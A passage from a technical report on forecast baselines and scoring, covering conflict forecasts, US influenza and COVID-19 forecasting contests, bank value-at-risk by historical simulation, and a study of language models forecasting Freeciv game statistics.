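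The interval score is even less sensitive to warnings. It uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecast, and both are zero whenever the chance of any deaths is below 5 per cent. A forecaster who sees a 4 per cent risk of a catastrophic war gets the same score as one who sees none. In the grid benchmark made of random draws from the past 20 years, no forecast had more than 1.9 per cent non-zero draws, so the benchmark's interval score was identical to that of the zero forecast.

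The binned logarithmic score rewards warnings much more than the CRPS does. With 1,000 draws, an honest 1 per cent warning improves the expected score by about 18 per cent over always forecasting zero, compared with 1 per cent for the CRPS. But the logarithmic score does not depend on how far the forecast was from the outcome. A forecaster who gave a cell no chance of violence gets the same penalty whether 3 people die there or 3,000. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their model's yearly CRPS rose and fell almost exactly with the number of deaths, while its logarithmic score followed the number of cell-months with any deaths. Neither of these counts measures how well a forecaster anticipates new wars.

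VIEWS' earlier competition had a similar problem. On common measures, most of its models did worse than a forecast of no change, and even the most sophisticated ones failed to anticipate outbreaks of conflict in peaceful places. PRIO's account, *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, suggests training models on scores designed around what policymakers and aid groups need. In the later contest, the organisers let the scoring committee consider qualities that the three scores don't measure.

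A more direct test would score separately the countries and cells with no deaths in the previous 12 months. Conflictology always forecasts zero for these, so a model could improve on it only through successful warnings. False alarms would still count, because the analyst would choose the places by their past and not by what happened next. But few major wars begin in any six years, and one badly recorded month could again decide the result.

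## Influenza and COVID-19, when past seasons stop being a guide

Influenza follows the calendar far more closely than war does. In the United States it circulates mainly from November to April, so the date alone gives a forecaster useful information about how many people will be ill. A climatological forecast of influenza groups past observations by week of the season, much as a climatological weather forecast groups them by day of the year.

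Shemetov and Weber (2025), who forecast for a team at Carnegie Mellon University, describe one way to build a climatological forecast in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*. To forecast a state's hospital admissions in a given week, they collect its admissions from the same week of each past season and the three weeks on either side. The quantiles of those values are the forecast. Ten past seasons would supply 70 values. Another version converts admissions to rates and pools them across all states.

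The resulting forecast is narrow in the quiet months and wide in midwinter, because the peak falls in a different week each year. A sample for early January contains some seasons at their peak, some still rising and some already declining.

### Seven seasons before the pandemic

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting contest, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. Until the pandemic, teams forecast the percentage of doctor visits in which the patient had an influenza-like illness. Public data on this measure go back to 1997–98.

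*A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models from five institutions over the seven seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17. The forecasts covered ten regions and the country as a whole. The baseline was a smoothed distribution of past seasons and used no data from the current one.

The score was a modified logarithmic score, converted back into a probability. It is the geometric average of the probability that a model gave to values within about half a percentage point of the outcome, so higher is better. This tolerance makes the score improper. A forecaster who thinks 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 per cent are equally likely would score 0.76 on average by reporting that belief, but would score 1 by forecasting 3.0 per cent with certainty, because all three outcomes lie within the tolerance. The score therefore favours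 forecasts that are somewhat too sharp, which puts a wide historical distribution at a disadvantage.

Spreading the probability evenly over all values scored 0.08. The historical baseline averaged about 0.26 for forecasts one to four weeks ahead, ranging from 0.12 to 0.37 depending on the region, so knowing the week of the season roughly tripled the probability given to the right answer. The baseline did best in New England and worst in the region that includes Texas.

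Sixteen of the 22 models had a higher average score than the baseline over all seasons and targets. At one week ahead, 15 models beat the baseline in at least six of the seven seasons, but only seven did so at four weeks. The best model for these short-term forecasts, from Columbia University, scored 0.55, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31 at one, two, three and four weeks. The baseline does not use recent data, so its score hardly changes with lead time, and the model's advantage shrank from about 0.29 at one week to about 0.05 at four.

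Those lead times are also shorter than they sound. The latest available data described the week before last, so a one-week-ahead forecast covered a week that had already ended, and a four-week-ahead forecast reached only two weeks into the future.

Errors in recent data could also make the models less accurate. When the first report for a week was 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points too low, the scores of four leading models fell by an average of 0.29, as much as the Columbia model's lead at one week. Errors that large were rare, and they could not affect a baseline made only of earlier seasons.

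The models had a larger relative advantage over the baseline in forecasting the start of the season and the timing and height of its peak. The best model scored 0.36 on these targets and the baseline scored 0.14. But the baseline never changed during the season, whereas the models could use data showing that the peak had passed. Before the peak, only one model gave the correct height an average probability above 0.3.

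Reich and colleagues considered seven seasons a small sample, since an epidemic affects all regions at once. A year before COVID-19 reached the United States, they also warned against using the results to judge how the models would do in a pandemic.

### A baseline for a disease with no past seasons

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which CDC set up with Reich's laboratory in April 2020, collected weekly forecasts of deaths. COVID-19 had no earlier seasons, so the hub used a form of persistence as its baseline. The baseline's median forecast was the number of deaths in the latest week, and its spread came from past week-to-week changes.

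*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes the construction, which CDC later adopted for influenza. Suppose a state recorded 100, 120, 150, 140, 180 and 200 deaths in six successive weeks. The weekly changes were +20, +30, −10, +40 and +20. The method adds the same changes with their signs reversed, which gives ten possible changes centred on zero. Adding these to the latest count produces a distribution for the next week from 160 to 240, with a median of 200. The method then smooths the distribution and removes any negative counts.

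Deaths rose in four of the five intervals, but the baseline gives a rise and a fall the same probability, so its median stays at the latest value for all four weeks ahead. The baseline resembles the "dynamic climatology" that Smith and colleagues built for global temperature, except that it uses each past change with both signs, which removes the trend.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 79 weeks of these forecasts, from April 2020 to October 2021, using the weighted interval score (WIS), which suits forecasts submitted as a set of quantiles. For a single interval, the score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. In the paper's example, a 50 per cent interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30, so the width is 20, the penalty is (2/0.5) × 10 = 40, and the score is 60. The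 WIS combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the median. With the usual weights, it equals twice the average quantile loss, so it approximates the CRPS.

Epidemiologists usually report a relative WIS, which is the model's score divided by the baseline's, adjusted for the difficulty of the weeks and places that each team forecast. One minus the relative WIS is a skill score.

Cramer and colleagues compared 27 models with the baseline, which repeats the latest count, and 18 beat it. The best was the Hub's own ensemble, which combined all the eligible submissions and had a relative WIS of 0.61, or a skill of 0.39. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. The other nine models were no better than the baseline, and the worst had three times its error.

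Many of the models were overconfident, and three had 95 per cent intervals that contained less than 35 per cent of outcomes. The baseline's intervals contained 88 per cent, more than all but three of the other models' intervals did.

When a state reported a backlog of old deaths in a single week, the baseline repeated the spike as its forecast for the following weeks. Most models did not, so part of their measured skill over the baseline came from handling bad data better.

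### Forecasts around a turn

Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined separately, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained less than 80 per cent of outcomes.

A model that follows the trend gains on the baseline while growth continues, but it can lose that gain at the peak unless it predicts the turn. Suppose weekly deaths rise from 100 to 140 and then 196, growing 40 per cent a week. If that growth continues, the next count is 274. A forecast that extends the trend is right, while the baseline's median, still 196, is 78 too low. If the wave peaks instead and the next count is 190, the baseline misses by 6 and the trend forecast by 84.

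Hospitals most need warning at turning points, but Cramer and colleagues caution against scoring only those weeks, because of the forecaster's dilemma. The ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts had a lower average error than the baseline's in all 79 weeks. For one-week-ahead forecasts, the baseline did better in three weeks.

### Influenza disappears and comes back

Influenza almost vanished from the United States in the winter of 2020–21, probably because of precautions against COVID-19. CDC held no forecasting contest that season. Influenza returned in two waves in 2021–22, and the second peaked between April and June. The next season started early, and national hospital admissions peaked at 26,600 a week in early December 2022.

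A baseline built from past seasons would have forecast an epidemic for the winter of 2020–21, when there was hardly any influenza. In the spring of 2022 it would have forecast a decline while hospital admissions were rising, and that autumn it would have predicted too late a peak.

CDC also had a more practical reason to drop the historical baseline. COVID-19 causes influenza-like illness and had changed how often people went to the doctor, so the old measure no longer tracked influenza well. FluSight switched to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, but most hospitals were not required to report these until February 2022. The new series had no normal past seasons, so CDC adopted the Hub's latest-value baseline.

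Only six of the 22 other models that Mathis and colleagues evaluated beat this baseline in 2021–22, compared with 12 of 17 in 2022–23. The forecasts themselves had become less accurate, so the larger share is not evidence of progress.

| Season | Baseline's WIS | CDC ensemble's WIS | Ensemble's relative WIS | Other models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 17.0 | 13.9 | 0.82 | 6 of 22 |
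| 2022–23 | 67.7 | 51.7 | 0.77 | 12 of 17 |

*Scores for admissions at state level, from Mathis and colleagues. Lower is better. The counts include the ensemble.*

The ensemble's error nearly quadrupled, but its skill rose slightly because the baseline's error grew even more. Admissions were far higher in 2022–23 and changed quickly, which made the latest value a poor guide to the following weeks. In late November 2022, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals for one week ahead captured only 29 per cent of outcomes. The baseline was also overconfident that season, with 70 to 79 per cent of outcomes inside its 95 per cent intervals, depending on lead time. Its spread came from the changes in a short record, so it would have been too narrow for a rise steeper than any in that record.

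The scale used for scoring can matter as much as the season. A model from Johns Hopkins University had the worst relative WIS in 2022–23, at 1.88. When Mathis and colleagues scored the logarithms of the counts, which gives less weight to large errors in large states, the model's relative WIS was 0.82, better than the baseline.

### The seasons up to 2024–25

The 2023–24 season was within the usual range for timing and size. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, which uses the logarithmic scale, the baseline outperformed only nine of the 28 submitted models. The CDC ensemble outperformed 27 of them, although its 50 per cent intervals missed the rise in November and the decline in January.

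In the following season, 2024–25, 127.1 people per 100,000 were hospitalized with influenza, the highest rate since 2010–11, according to CIDRAP's *US data highlight severity of 2024-25 flu season*. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) include this season in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*.

| Season | Baseline's WIS | CDC ensemble's WIS | Ensemble's skill |
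|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 85 | 62 | 0.27 |
| 2023–24 | 57 | 43 | 0.26 |
| 2024–25 | 125 | 75 | 0.40 |

*State-level scores from Frutos and colleagues. The skill is calculated from their unrounded ratios. Their 2022–23 scores cover fewer weeks than those of Mathis and colleagues.*

In 2024–25, the ensemble had both its largest error and its highest skill. Admissions peaked several times and changed rapidly that season, and the baseline's error more than doubled.

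Frutos and colleagues also tested whether CDC should give more weight to models that had recently done well. As with a climatological record, this requires choosing how far back to look. For the states, weighting by performance over the last six weeks reduced the ensemble's error by 8 per cent in 2022–23 and 3 per cent in 2023–24, but increased it by 1 per cent in 2024–25. Weighting by the last two weeks reduced it by 13, 3 and 4 per cent in the same seasons. A short window may suit a season with abrupt changes, but three seasons are too few to establish this, and they still favour the unweighted ensemble for its stability.

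Influenza is peaking in winter again. Admissions peaked at the end of December 2023, and the hospitalization rate peaked in early February 2025. The next peak came in the week ending 27 December 2025, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. Past seasons should therefore be informative again if the forecaster chooses the right ones.

Shemetov and Weber excluded 2020–21 and 2021–22 as anomalous, which left them only two seasons of admissions data before 2024–25. By the 1/(n + 1) rule for records, a third season would have a one in three chance of exceeding both even if nothing had changed. The 2024–25 season was much worse than either. Even so, a weighted mixture of this short climatology and a straight line through the last four weeks did surprisingly well for a simple method.

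The same approach failed for COVID-19. At the start of the season, the team relied on a climatology that greatly overestimated admissions in states where no winter wave arrived. COVID-19 has had waves in late summer as well as winter, so the week of the year is much less useful for predicting it than for predicting influenza.

### Why skill before and after the change is not comparable

In the seven influenza seasons before the pandemic, fewer models beat the baseline as lead time grew. For COVID-19 deaths, more models did. Eleven had a lower average error than the baseline at one week, and 19 did at four weeks, even though every model's error grew with lead time. The results differ because the influenza baseline was built from past seasons and is equally good at all lead times, whereas the COVID-19 baseline used the latest value, which becomes outdated.

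A simple calculation reproduces both patterns. Suppose influenza activity departs from its seasonal average with standard deviation s, 90 per cent of each week's departure carries over to the next, and the seasonal average rises by 0.2s a week. An ideal forecaster knows the seasonal average and the current departure. The earlier formulas for climatology, persistence and their best combination then apply with r = 0.9^h at h weeks ahead, except that the seasonal rise adds (0.2hs)² to the squared error of persistence.

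| Weeks ahead | Skill against past seasons | Skill against the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

*Skill of the same ideal forecaster in squared error.*

This forecaster's predictions look excellent at one week and much weaker at four when compared with past seasons, but modest at one week and best at four when compared with the latest value. An analyst who compared a one-week skill of 0.81 from before the pandemic with 0.21 from after it would wrongly conclude that the forecasts had become much worse, when only the baseline had changed.

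A break in the process makes the difference extreme. If activity settles three standard deviations below its seasonal average, the historical baseline's squared error rises tenfold. Repeating last week's value then has a skill of about 0.98 against the historical baseline and zero against the latest-value baseline, which makes the same forecast. In 2020–21, a forecast would have scored well against the historical baseline just by reflecting the absence of influenza. That would have earned no skill against the latest-value baseline, which is therefore a better test of whether a model can anticipate the next change. However, a model can gain skill against the latest-value baseline by predicting the usual early-winter rise in influenza, which anyone could learn from past seasons.

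FluSight changed its target and its score along with its baseline. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, which covers ten seasons from 2014–15 to 2024–25, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) therefore use the logarithmic score for the earlier doctor-visit forecasts and the relative WIS, on a logarithmic scale, for the later hospital forecasts. These results do not show whether forecasts became more accurate over the decade, but rankings within a season are still meaningful. CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models before the pandemic, but not consistently afterwards.

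Existing data could close part of the gap. The doctor-visit record is long enough to compute a latest-value baseline for all seven seasons that Reich and colleagues studied, and to rescore the old forecasts against it. Scoring hospital-admission forecasts against a historical baseline is harder, because that baseline would still rest on very few seasons. For future contests, Murphy's advice to combine climatology and persistence would suit influenza well. Shemetov and Weber's mixture is already close to such a baseline, and to beat it a model would have to use more information than the time of year and the direction of change over the last four weeks.

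## Bank value-at-risk read off recent losses

Every trading day, large banks forecast how much their trading portfolios could lose by the end of the next. The usual measure is value-at-risk (VaR), a quantile of the loss distribution. A bank whose one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is $10 million expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators also use VaR to set part of the capital a bank must hold to absorb losses.

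*The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks* (Pérignon and Smith, 2010) found that historical simulation was by far the most popular way to calculate VaR in banks' disclosures from 1996 to 2005. In this method, a bank takes the changes in prices, interest rates and exchange rates on each of the last 250 or 500 trading days, roughly one or two years. It applies each day's changes to today's portfolio and sorts the resulting profits and losses. *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) explains that with 250 days, each outcome has a weight of 0.4 per cent, so the 99 per cent VaR is the third-largest loss.

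This VaR estimate is a climatological forecast of one extreme quantile, and it rests on two or three observations. It applies past market moves to the bank's current portfolio. A bank that halves its positions therefore halves its VaR immediately, but if the market becomes twice as volatile, the estimate changes only as new days enter the window. The estimate is also noisy. If returns are independent and normally distributed, its standard error is about 10 per cent of the true VaR with 250 days of data and 7 per cent with 500.

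### When volatility doubles

Suppose daily returns over a 250-day window follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The correct 99 per cent VaR is 2.33. If the standard deviation then doubles overnight, the correct VaR rises to 4.65, but the estimate from the window is still 2.33, and losses now exceed it on 12 per cent of days.

After 50 days, a fifth of the window comes from the new regime. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, the estimate v is roughly the solution of

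0.8[1 − Φ(v)] + 0.2[1 − Φ(v/2)] = 0.01,

which is 3.32. Losses still exceed it on about 5 per cent of days.

| Days since the change | Estimate after volatility doubles (correct: 4.65) | Days with a larger loss | Estimate after volatility halves again (correct: 2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 12.2% | 4.65 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 10.5% | 4.62 |
| 25 | 2.83 | 7.9% | 4.57 |
| 50 | 3.32 | 4.8% | 4.48 |
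| 125 | 4.11 | 2.0% | 4.11 |
| 200 | 4.48 | 1.2% | 3.32 |
| 250 | 4.65 | 1.0% | 2.33 |

*Calculated for a bell curve and a 250-day window, in old standard deviations, ignoring sampling noise.*

Over the first 250 days, the bank should expect about eight losses above its VaR instead of 2.5, half of them in the first 50 days. With a 500-day window, VaR adjusts even more slowly. After 50 days it has reached only 2.83, and losses exceed it on 8 per cent of days.

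The last column shows the reverse error. When volatility returns to its old level after a turbulent year, the estimate hardly falls at first, because a few large losses are enough to keep it high. After 50 calm days it is still 4.48, almost twice the correct figure, and the probability of a loss larger than that is about four in a million. Nearly half of the fall comes in the last 50 days, most of a year after calm returned.

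The quantile loss penalizes a VaR for being too low or too high. The old estimate's expected score is 2.7 times that of the correct VaR on the first day after volatility doubles, and 1.7 times on the first day after it halves. Regulators use a cruder backtest, which counts exceptions, the days in the past 250 on which the portfolio lost more than its VaR. A VaR that is far too high passes this test because it produces no exceptions.

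Backtesting is also weak at detecting a VaR that is too low. US rules start to raise a bank's capital requirement at five exceptions. If exceptions are independent, a correct VaR has an 11 per cent chance of producing five or more in 250 days. If the VaR is so low that losses exceed it twice as often as intended, there is still a 44 per cent chance of fewer than five.

### The crash of 1987

Pritsker calculated the VaR that historical simulation would have given an investor holding the S&P 500 index of US shares on 19 October 1987, the day of the worst stock market crash in decades. The next day, the VaR from a 250-day window was essentially unchanged. It was set by the third-largest loss in the window. The crash became the largest loss and moved the previous second-largest into third place, but that loss was almost equal to the one it replaced. At the 95 per cent level, the investor's losses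 exceeded the VaR on seven days that October, when one such day in 21 trading days would have been normal.

One remedy is to give recent days more weight. If each day has 99 per cent of the weight of the day after it, the latest day of a 250-day window counts for just over 1 per cent, and a record loss immediately becomes the 99 per cent VaR. This worked for the investor who held shares. But an investor who had bet on a fall made a large profit on the day of the crash, and because the weighted method uses only losses, that investor's VaR did not rise. The investor then lost more than the VaR on each of the next two days as the market partly recovered.

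To measure the errors directly, Pritsker generated 200 years of artificial data for each of several exchange rates, using volatility models fitted to the real ones, so that the true VaR was known every day. When volatility is at its average in these models, the true VaR should rise after any unusually large move in either direction, which happens on about 32 per cent of days. The historical estimate can rise only after a loss larger than the current VaR, which happens on about 1 per cent of days. Its typical error was around a quarter of the true VaR, and the errors persisted, with an autocorrelation still about 0.5 after 50 days. In one two-year stretch for the British pound, the true VaR was 40 to 100 per cent above the estimate for about ten weeks.

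Yet losses exceeded the estimate on only about 1.5 per cent of all days, close to the intended 1 per cent. Like other climatological forecasts, historical simulation was nearly calibrated over the long run but badly wrong for months at a time.

### Exceptions at real banks

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined the daily results of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had only 16 exceptions in about 3,600 bank-days, while a correct VaR would have produced about 36. But 14 of the 16 came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. The banks' VaRs were too low during those three months and too high for most of the rest of the period.

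The comparison was with a GARCH model, a standard way to forecast volatility from recent returns. Its basic equation is

hₜ₊₁ = a₀ + a₁rₜ² + b₁hₜ

where hₜ is the variance forecast for day t, rₜ is that day's return measured from its expected value, and the other terms are constants fitted to the data. A large gain or loss raises the forecast for the next day, and the effect then fades. Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted the model to each bank's total daily trading results, with no information about what the bank held.

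This simple GARCH model had 43 exceptions, about 1.2 per cent of days, and its average VaR was lower than the bank's own at five of the six banks. During the three turbulent months, its VaR rose by 80 to 250 per cent at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaR changed by between −20 and +30 per cent. It still had 20 exceptions in those months, more than the banks' models did, though total losses beyond VaR were about the same for both.

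Regulators required the banks' estimates to reflect at least a year of market data, which limited how fast the banks could react. Banks also had a reason to keep VaR high in normal times, because backtesting penalises only exceptions. Some of the excess came from accounting, because the banks' trading results included fee income that their VaR models left out.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found the same pattern on a larger scale at five US banks before and during the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. Three of the banks used standard historical simulation, and a fourth used a version that gave recent volatility more weight. The table compares the banks' own VaRs with three alternatives calculated from a two-year window of each bank's past trading results. Filtered historical simulation combines past returns with a volatility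 forecast.

| Bank | Own VaR, before crisis | Own VaR, crisis | Historical simulation, crisis | GARCH, crisis | Filtered historical simulation, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

*Share of days with an exception, from O'Brien and Szerszen. The intended share is 1%.*

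During the crisis, exceptions averaged 5.0 per cent of days for the banks' own VaRs and 4.5 per cent for plain historical simulation, but about 3 per cent for the two methods that follow volatility. Those two still had about three times as many exceptions as they should have, though their exceptions clustered much less.

It is less clear whether a bank's VaR helps predict the next day's volatility. Pérignon and Smith concluded that VaR from historical simulation contained very little information about it. In O'Brien and Szerszen's data, however, the banks' own VaRs were significantly correlated with the size of the next day's profit or loss at three of the five banks during the crisis, while historical simulation based only on past trading results had a significant correlation at just one. The banks' VaRs probably did better because a bank applies past market moves to its current positions,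 so its VaR reflects current holdings even when the market data are old.

The next large test came in March 2020. In *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) counted 57 exceptions in the first quarter at nine of the most important US banks, about ten times the expected number. The total across all US banks was 207, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. The highest count since then was 34, in the second quarter of 2025, after President Trump's April tariff announcement shook markets. *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports that BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two exceptions each that month.

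A bank can have an exception on a day when it makes money, because the US test uses the hypothetical result of holding the previous day's portfolio unchanged and leaves out fees and new trades. In March 2020, the largest banks' income from new trades more than covered the losses on their existing positions. Trading revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2025. Goldman Sachs had two exceptions that quarter, of $153 million and $142 million, while its trading revenue averaged $119 million a day, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*.

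### Rescaling past returns

Filtered historical simulation, which Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper introduced in 1999, keeps the historical sample but adjusts each return to current volatility. The bank estimates the volatility on each past day, usually with a GARCH model, and divides that day's return by it. It then multiplies the results by today's volatility and reads off the 99 per cent loss as before. A 2 per cent loss on a day when volatility was 1 per cent becomes a 4 per cent loss if volatility is now 2 per cent. The distribution still takes its shape, including its fat tails, from the historical sample, but its width depends on recent returns.

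In the doubling example, suppose the variance estimate gives 6 per cent of its weight to the latest squared return and the rest to the previous estimate. The VaR reaches about 3.6 after ten days and 4.6 after fifty, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 for the plain window. When calm returns, it falls to about 2.5 within fifty days, while the plain window's VaR is still 4.5.

*The Historical Simulation Method for Value-at-Risk*, a review of earlier studies, ranks the filtered method best at keeping the exception rate correct as conditions change. Tran, Gilder and Joseph, in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, compared other methods at seven banks from 2001 to 2014. Plain historical simulation was among the more accurate in normal markets, but fat-tailed GARCH models did better during the crisis.

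The filtered method also has weaknesses. Regulators long set capital from a ten-day VaR, which the method estimates by drawing ten past shocks to simulate ten days in a row. Pritsker tested this with two years of data and the exact volatility model, and the method still understated the true VaR about two thirds of the time, by an average of 10 per cent in those cases. With 500 past shocks, the method cannot draw one more extreme than the largest of them, but about 4 per cent of real ten-day periods should contain a shock that extreme.

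The simplest version of this method also assumes that shocks in different markets stay related in the same way, which is a problem for portfolios with many holdings. Pritsker split data on ten exchange rates from 1973 to 1986 in half and found that nearly all the correlations had changed between the two periods. Old shocks could therefore make a risky combination of positions look hedged.

Volatility models can also overreact. In O'Brien and Szerszen's crisis data, GARCH forecasts tended to overshoot after one very large loss, which kept VaR high on the quieter days that followed. These models cannot anticipate the first shock either. For a test portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds, Abboud and colleagues found nine exceptions in the first quarter of 2020 with historical simulation and six with their best GARCH model, when fewer than one was expected. The GARCH model had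 eleven when it used week-old data and parameters unchanged since 2019.

### Capital requirements that rise in a crisis

A VaR that responds quickly also raises capital requirements quickly. Ten days after volatility doubles, the filtered VaR in the example has risen by 54 per cent and the plain one by 8 per cent. The filtered VaR is the better forecast, but it raises the capital that banks must hold just as they are losing money. They may respond by selling assets or lending less, which makes the crisis worse. Regulators call such requirements procyclical.

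After the 2007–09 crisis, regulators added a second measure, stressed VaR. The bank applies the market moves of the most stressful period on record to today's portfolio. Before 2020 that almost always meant 2008. The main part of the US requirement became

capital = m × (VaR + stressed VaR),

where the multiplier m depends on the number of exceptions in the past 250 trading days.

| Exceptions | 0–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 or more |
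|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

*US rules, from Abboud and colleagues.*

Suppose volatility in the stressed period was three times its calm level, so that stressed VaR is always 6.98. In calm times the sum of current and stressed VaR is 9.31, and multiplying by m = 3 gives a capital requirement of 27.9. Fifty days after volatility doubles, the plain historical VaR has risen by 43 per cent, but the sum has risen by only 11 per cent because stressed VaR is constant. This stability requires the bank to hold four times as much capital in calm years as it would need if the requirement used current VaR alone.

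The multiplier, m, undoes much of the stability. By then the bank can expect about six exceptions, two from the last 200 calm days and four from the 50 turbulent ones. That raises m to 3.5 and the requirement to 36.1, an increase of 29 per cent. The penalty for VaR's slow response adds more to the requirement than the rise in VaR does.

In 2020, US regulators decided not to apply this penalty. They first capped each bank's multiplier at its level from the end of 2019, then excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March. Without the cap, requirements would have been about $3.3 billion higher. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) announced temporary relief in Britain, also to avoid procyclical requirements.

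Abboud and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, defend the decision by arguing that unusual markets, rather than poor models, caused the exceptions. The nine banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each, close to the best GARCH model's six. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the banks' portfolios differed from the test portfolio and, as Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, the banks tended to set VaR too high in normal times, which would have spared them some exceptions. The multiplier was also partly meant to cover possible changes in the distribution of returns over time, and the distribution did change.

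Some of the exceptions were predictable. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) used data from individual trading desks and found that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped to forecast new ones, as did the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. Neither would have helped if the VaR models had used all available information. This was a real flaw in the models, so the stronger argument for relief is that March 2020 was a harmful time to penalise it by raising the multiplier.

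JP Morgan got no such relief in 2025. Its multiplier rose to 3.5 after the second quarter, which corresponds to six exceptions in 250 days. People familiar with the bank told Global Trading that the increase was automatic.

New Basel standards, the international rules for bank capital, make capital requirements still more stable. For banks that use their own models, the requirement is based on expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a given quantile, calculated only for stressed conditions. Current volatility therefore has little direct effect on capital. Exceptions can still raise a multiplier or force a trading desk to stop using its own model, but supervisors may waive both penalties in a crisis. Banks were still adding the two VaR measures together in April 2025, according to *Tariff turbulence piles pressure on banks' VAR models*.

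A stressed period is still a sample of past outcomes, and a new crisis can exceed it. Abboud and colleagues compare the worst daily moves of early 2020 with the most extreme 1 per cent of moves in 2007–09, and find that the new ones were larger in most markets. The comparison makes that result more likely, because the worst day of a crisis will usually lie beyond the 99th percentile of an equally severe one. But even hypothetical scenarios fell short in places. In the Federal Reserve's harshest stress scenario for 2020, published that February, the extra yield on top-rated five-year municipal bonds rose by 0.28 percentage points, whereas the actual increase by the end of March was 2.15 points.

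## Language models forecasting growth that may break

A forecaster who follows recent data closely can overshoot, as some volatility models did after a single large loss. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run the same risk when they forecast a fast-growing series. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested many models on such series and found that the more capable ones forecast better in the short term but worse further ahead.

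Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many public benchmarks. The 28 models in the main comparison ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 114, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 155. For each lead time, Merrill and colleagues averaged each model's CRPS over all questions and computed the rank correlation between these averages and the index. They set the sign so that +1 means the models rank in the same order on forecasting as on capability, and −1 means the order is reversed.

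### Questions from a strategy game

The first set of questions comes from ForecastBench-Sim (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a benchmark built on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Computer players play a game to turn 60, and the forecaster receives a report of about 300 lines with each civilization's current state, its history at five-turn intervals and a log of events. The questions are about turns 90, 120 and so on up to 270. The game then continues, so the answers are available immediately. Because the games are newly generated, the outcomes cannot be in any model's training data.

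The numerical questions, 330 at each of the seven lead times, cover a civilization's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. A model answers with its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, and the researchers join these with straight lines to compute the CRPS. Nine models that Lee and colleagues checked could read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading probably explains little of the error.

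The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at turn 90 and −0.42 at turn 270 (95 per cent interval −0.72 to −0.02). Without OpenAI's ten models, the turn-270 correlation is −0.37 and no longer significant. Many of the 28 models are closely related, but when Merrill and colleagues kept one randomly chosen model from each of 16 families, the correlation was negative in all 10,000 draws.

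The reversal depends on whether the quantity can fall. At turn 270, the correlations were negative for treasury (−0.46), territory (−0.36), population (−0.12) and cities (−0.10), but positive for technologies (+0.22), which a civilization cannot lose in these games, and for overall score (+0.12). Only the treasury correlation is significant on its own. Treasury is also the least stable of the six quantities, falling more than 40 per cent from its peak in 91 per cent of cases.

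### Why the 90th percentile matters most

Scoring each quantile separately shows that the more capable models lost their advantage at the 90th percentile. For the four quantities that can fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy at that percentile went from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while at the 10th percentile it hardly changed. The more capable models raised their upper quantiles to follow the growth but left the lower ones roughly where they were.

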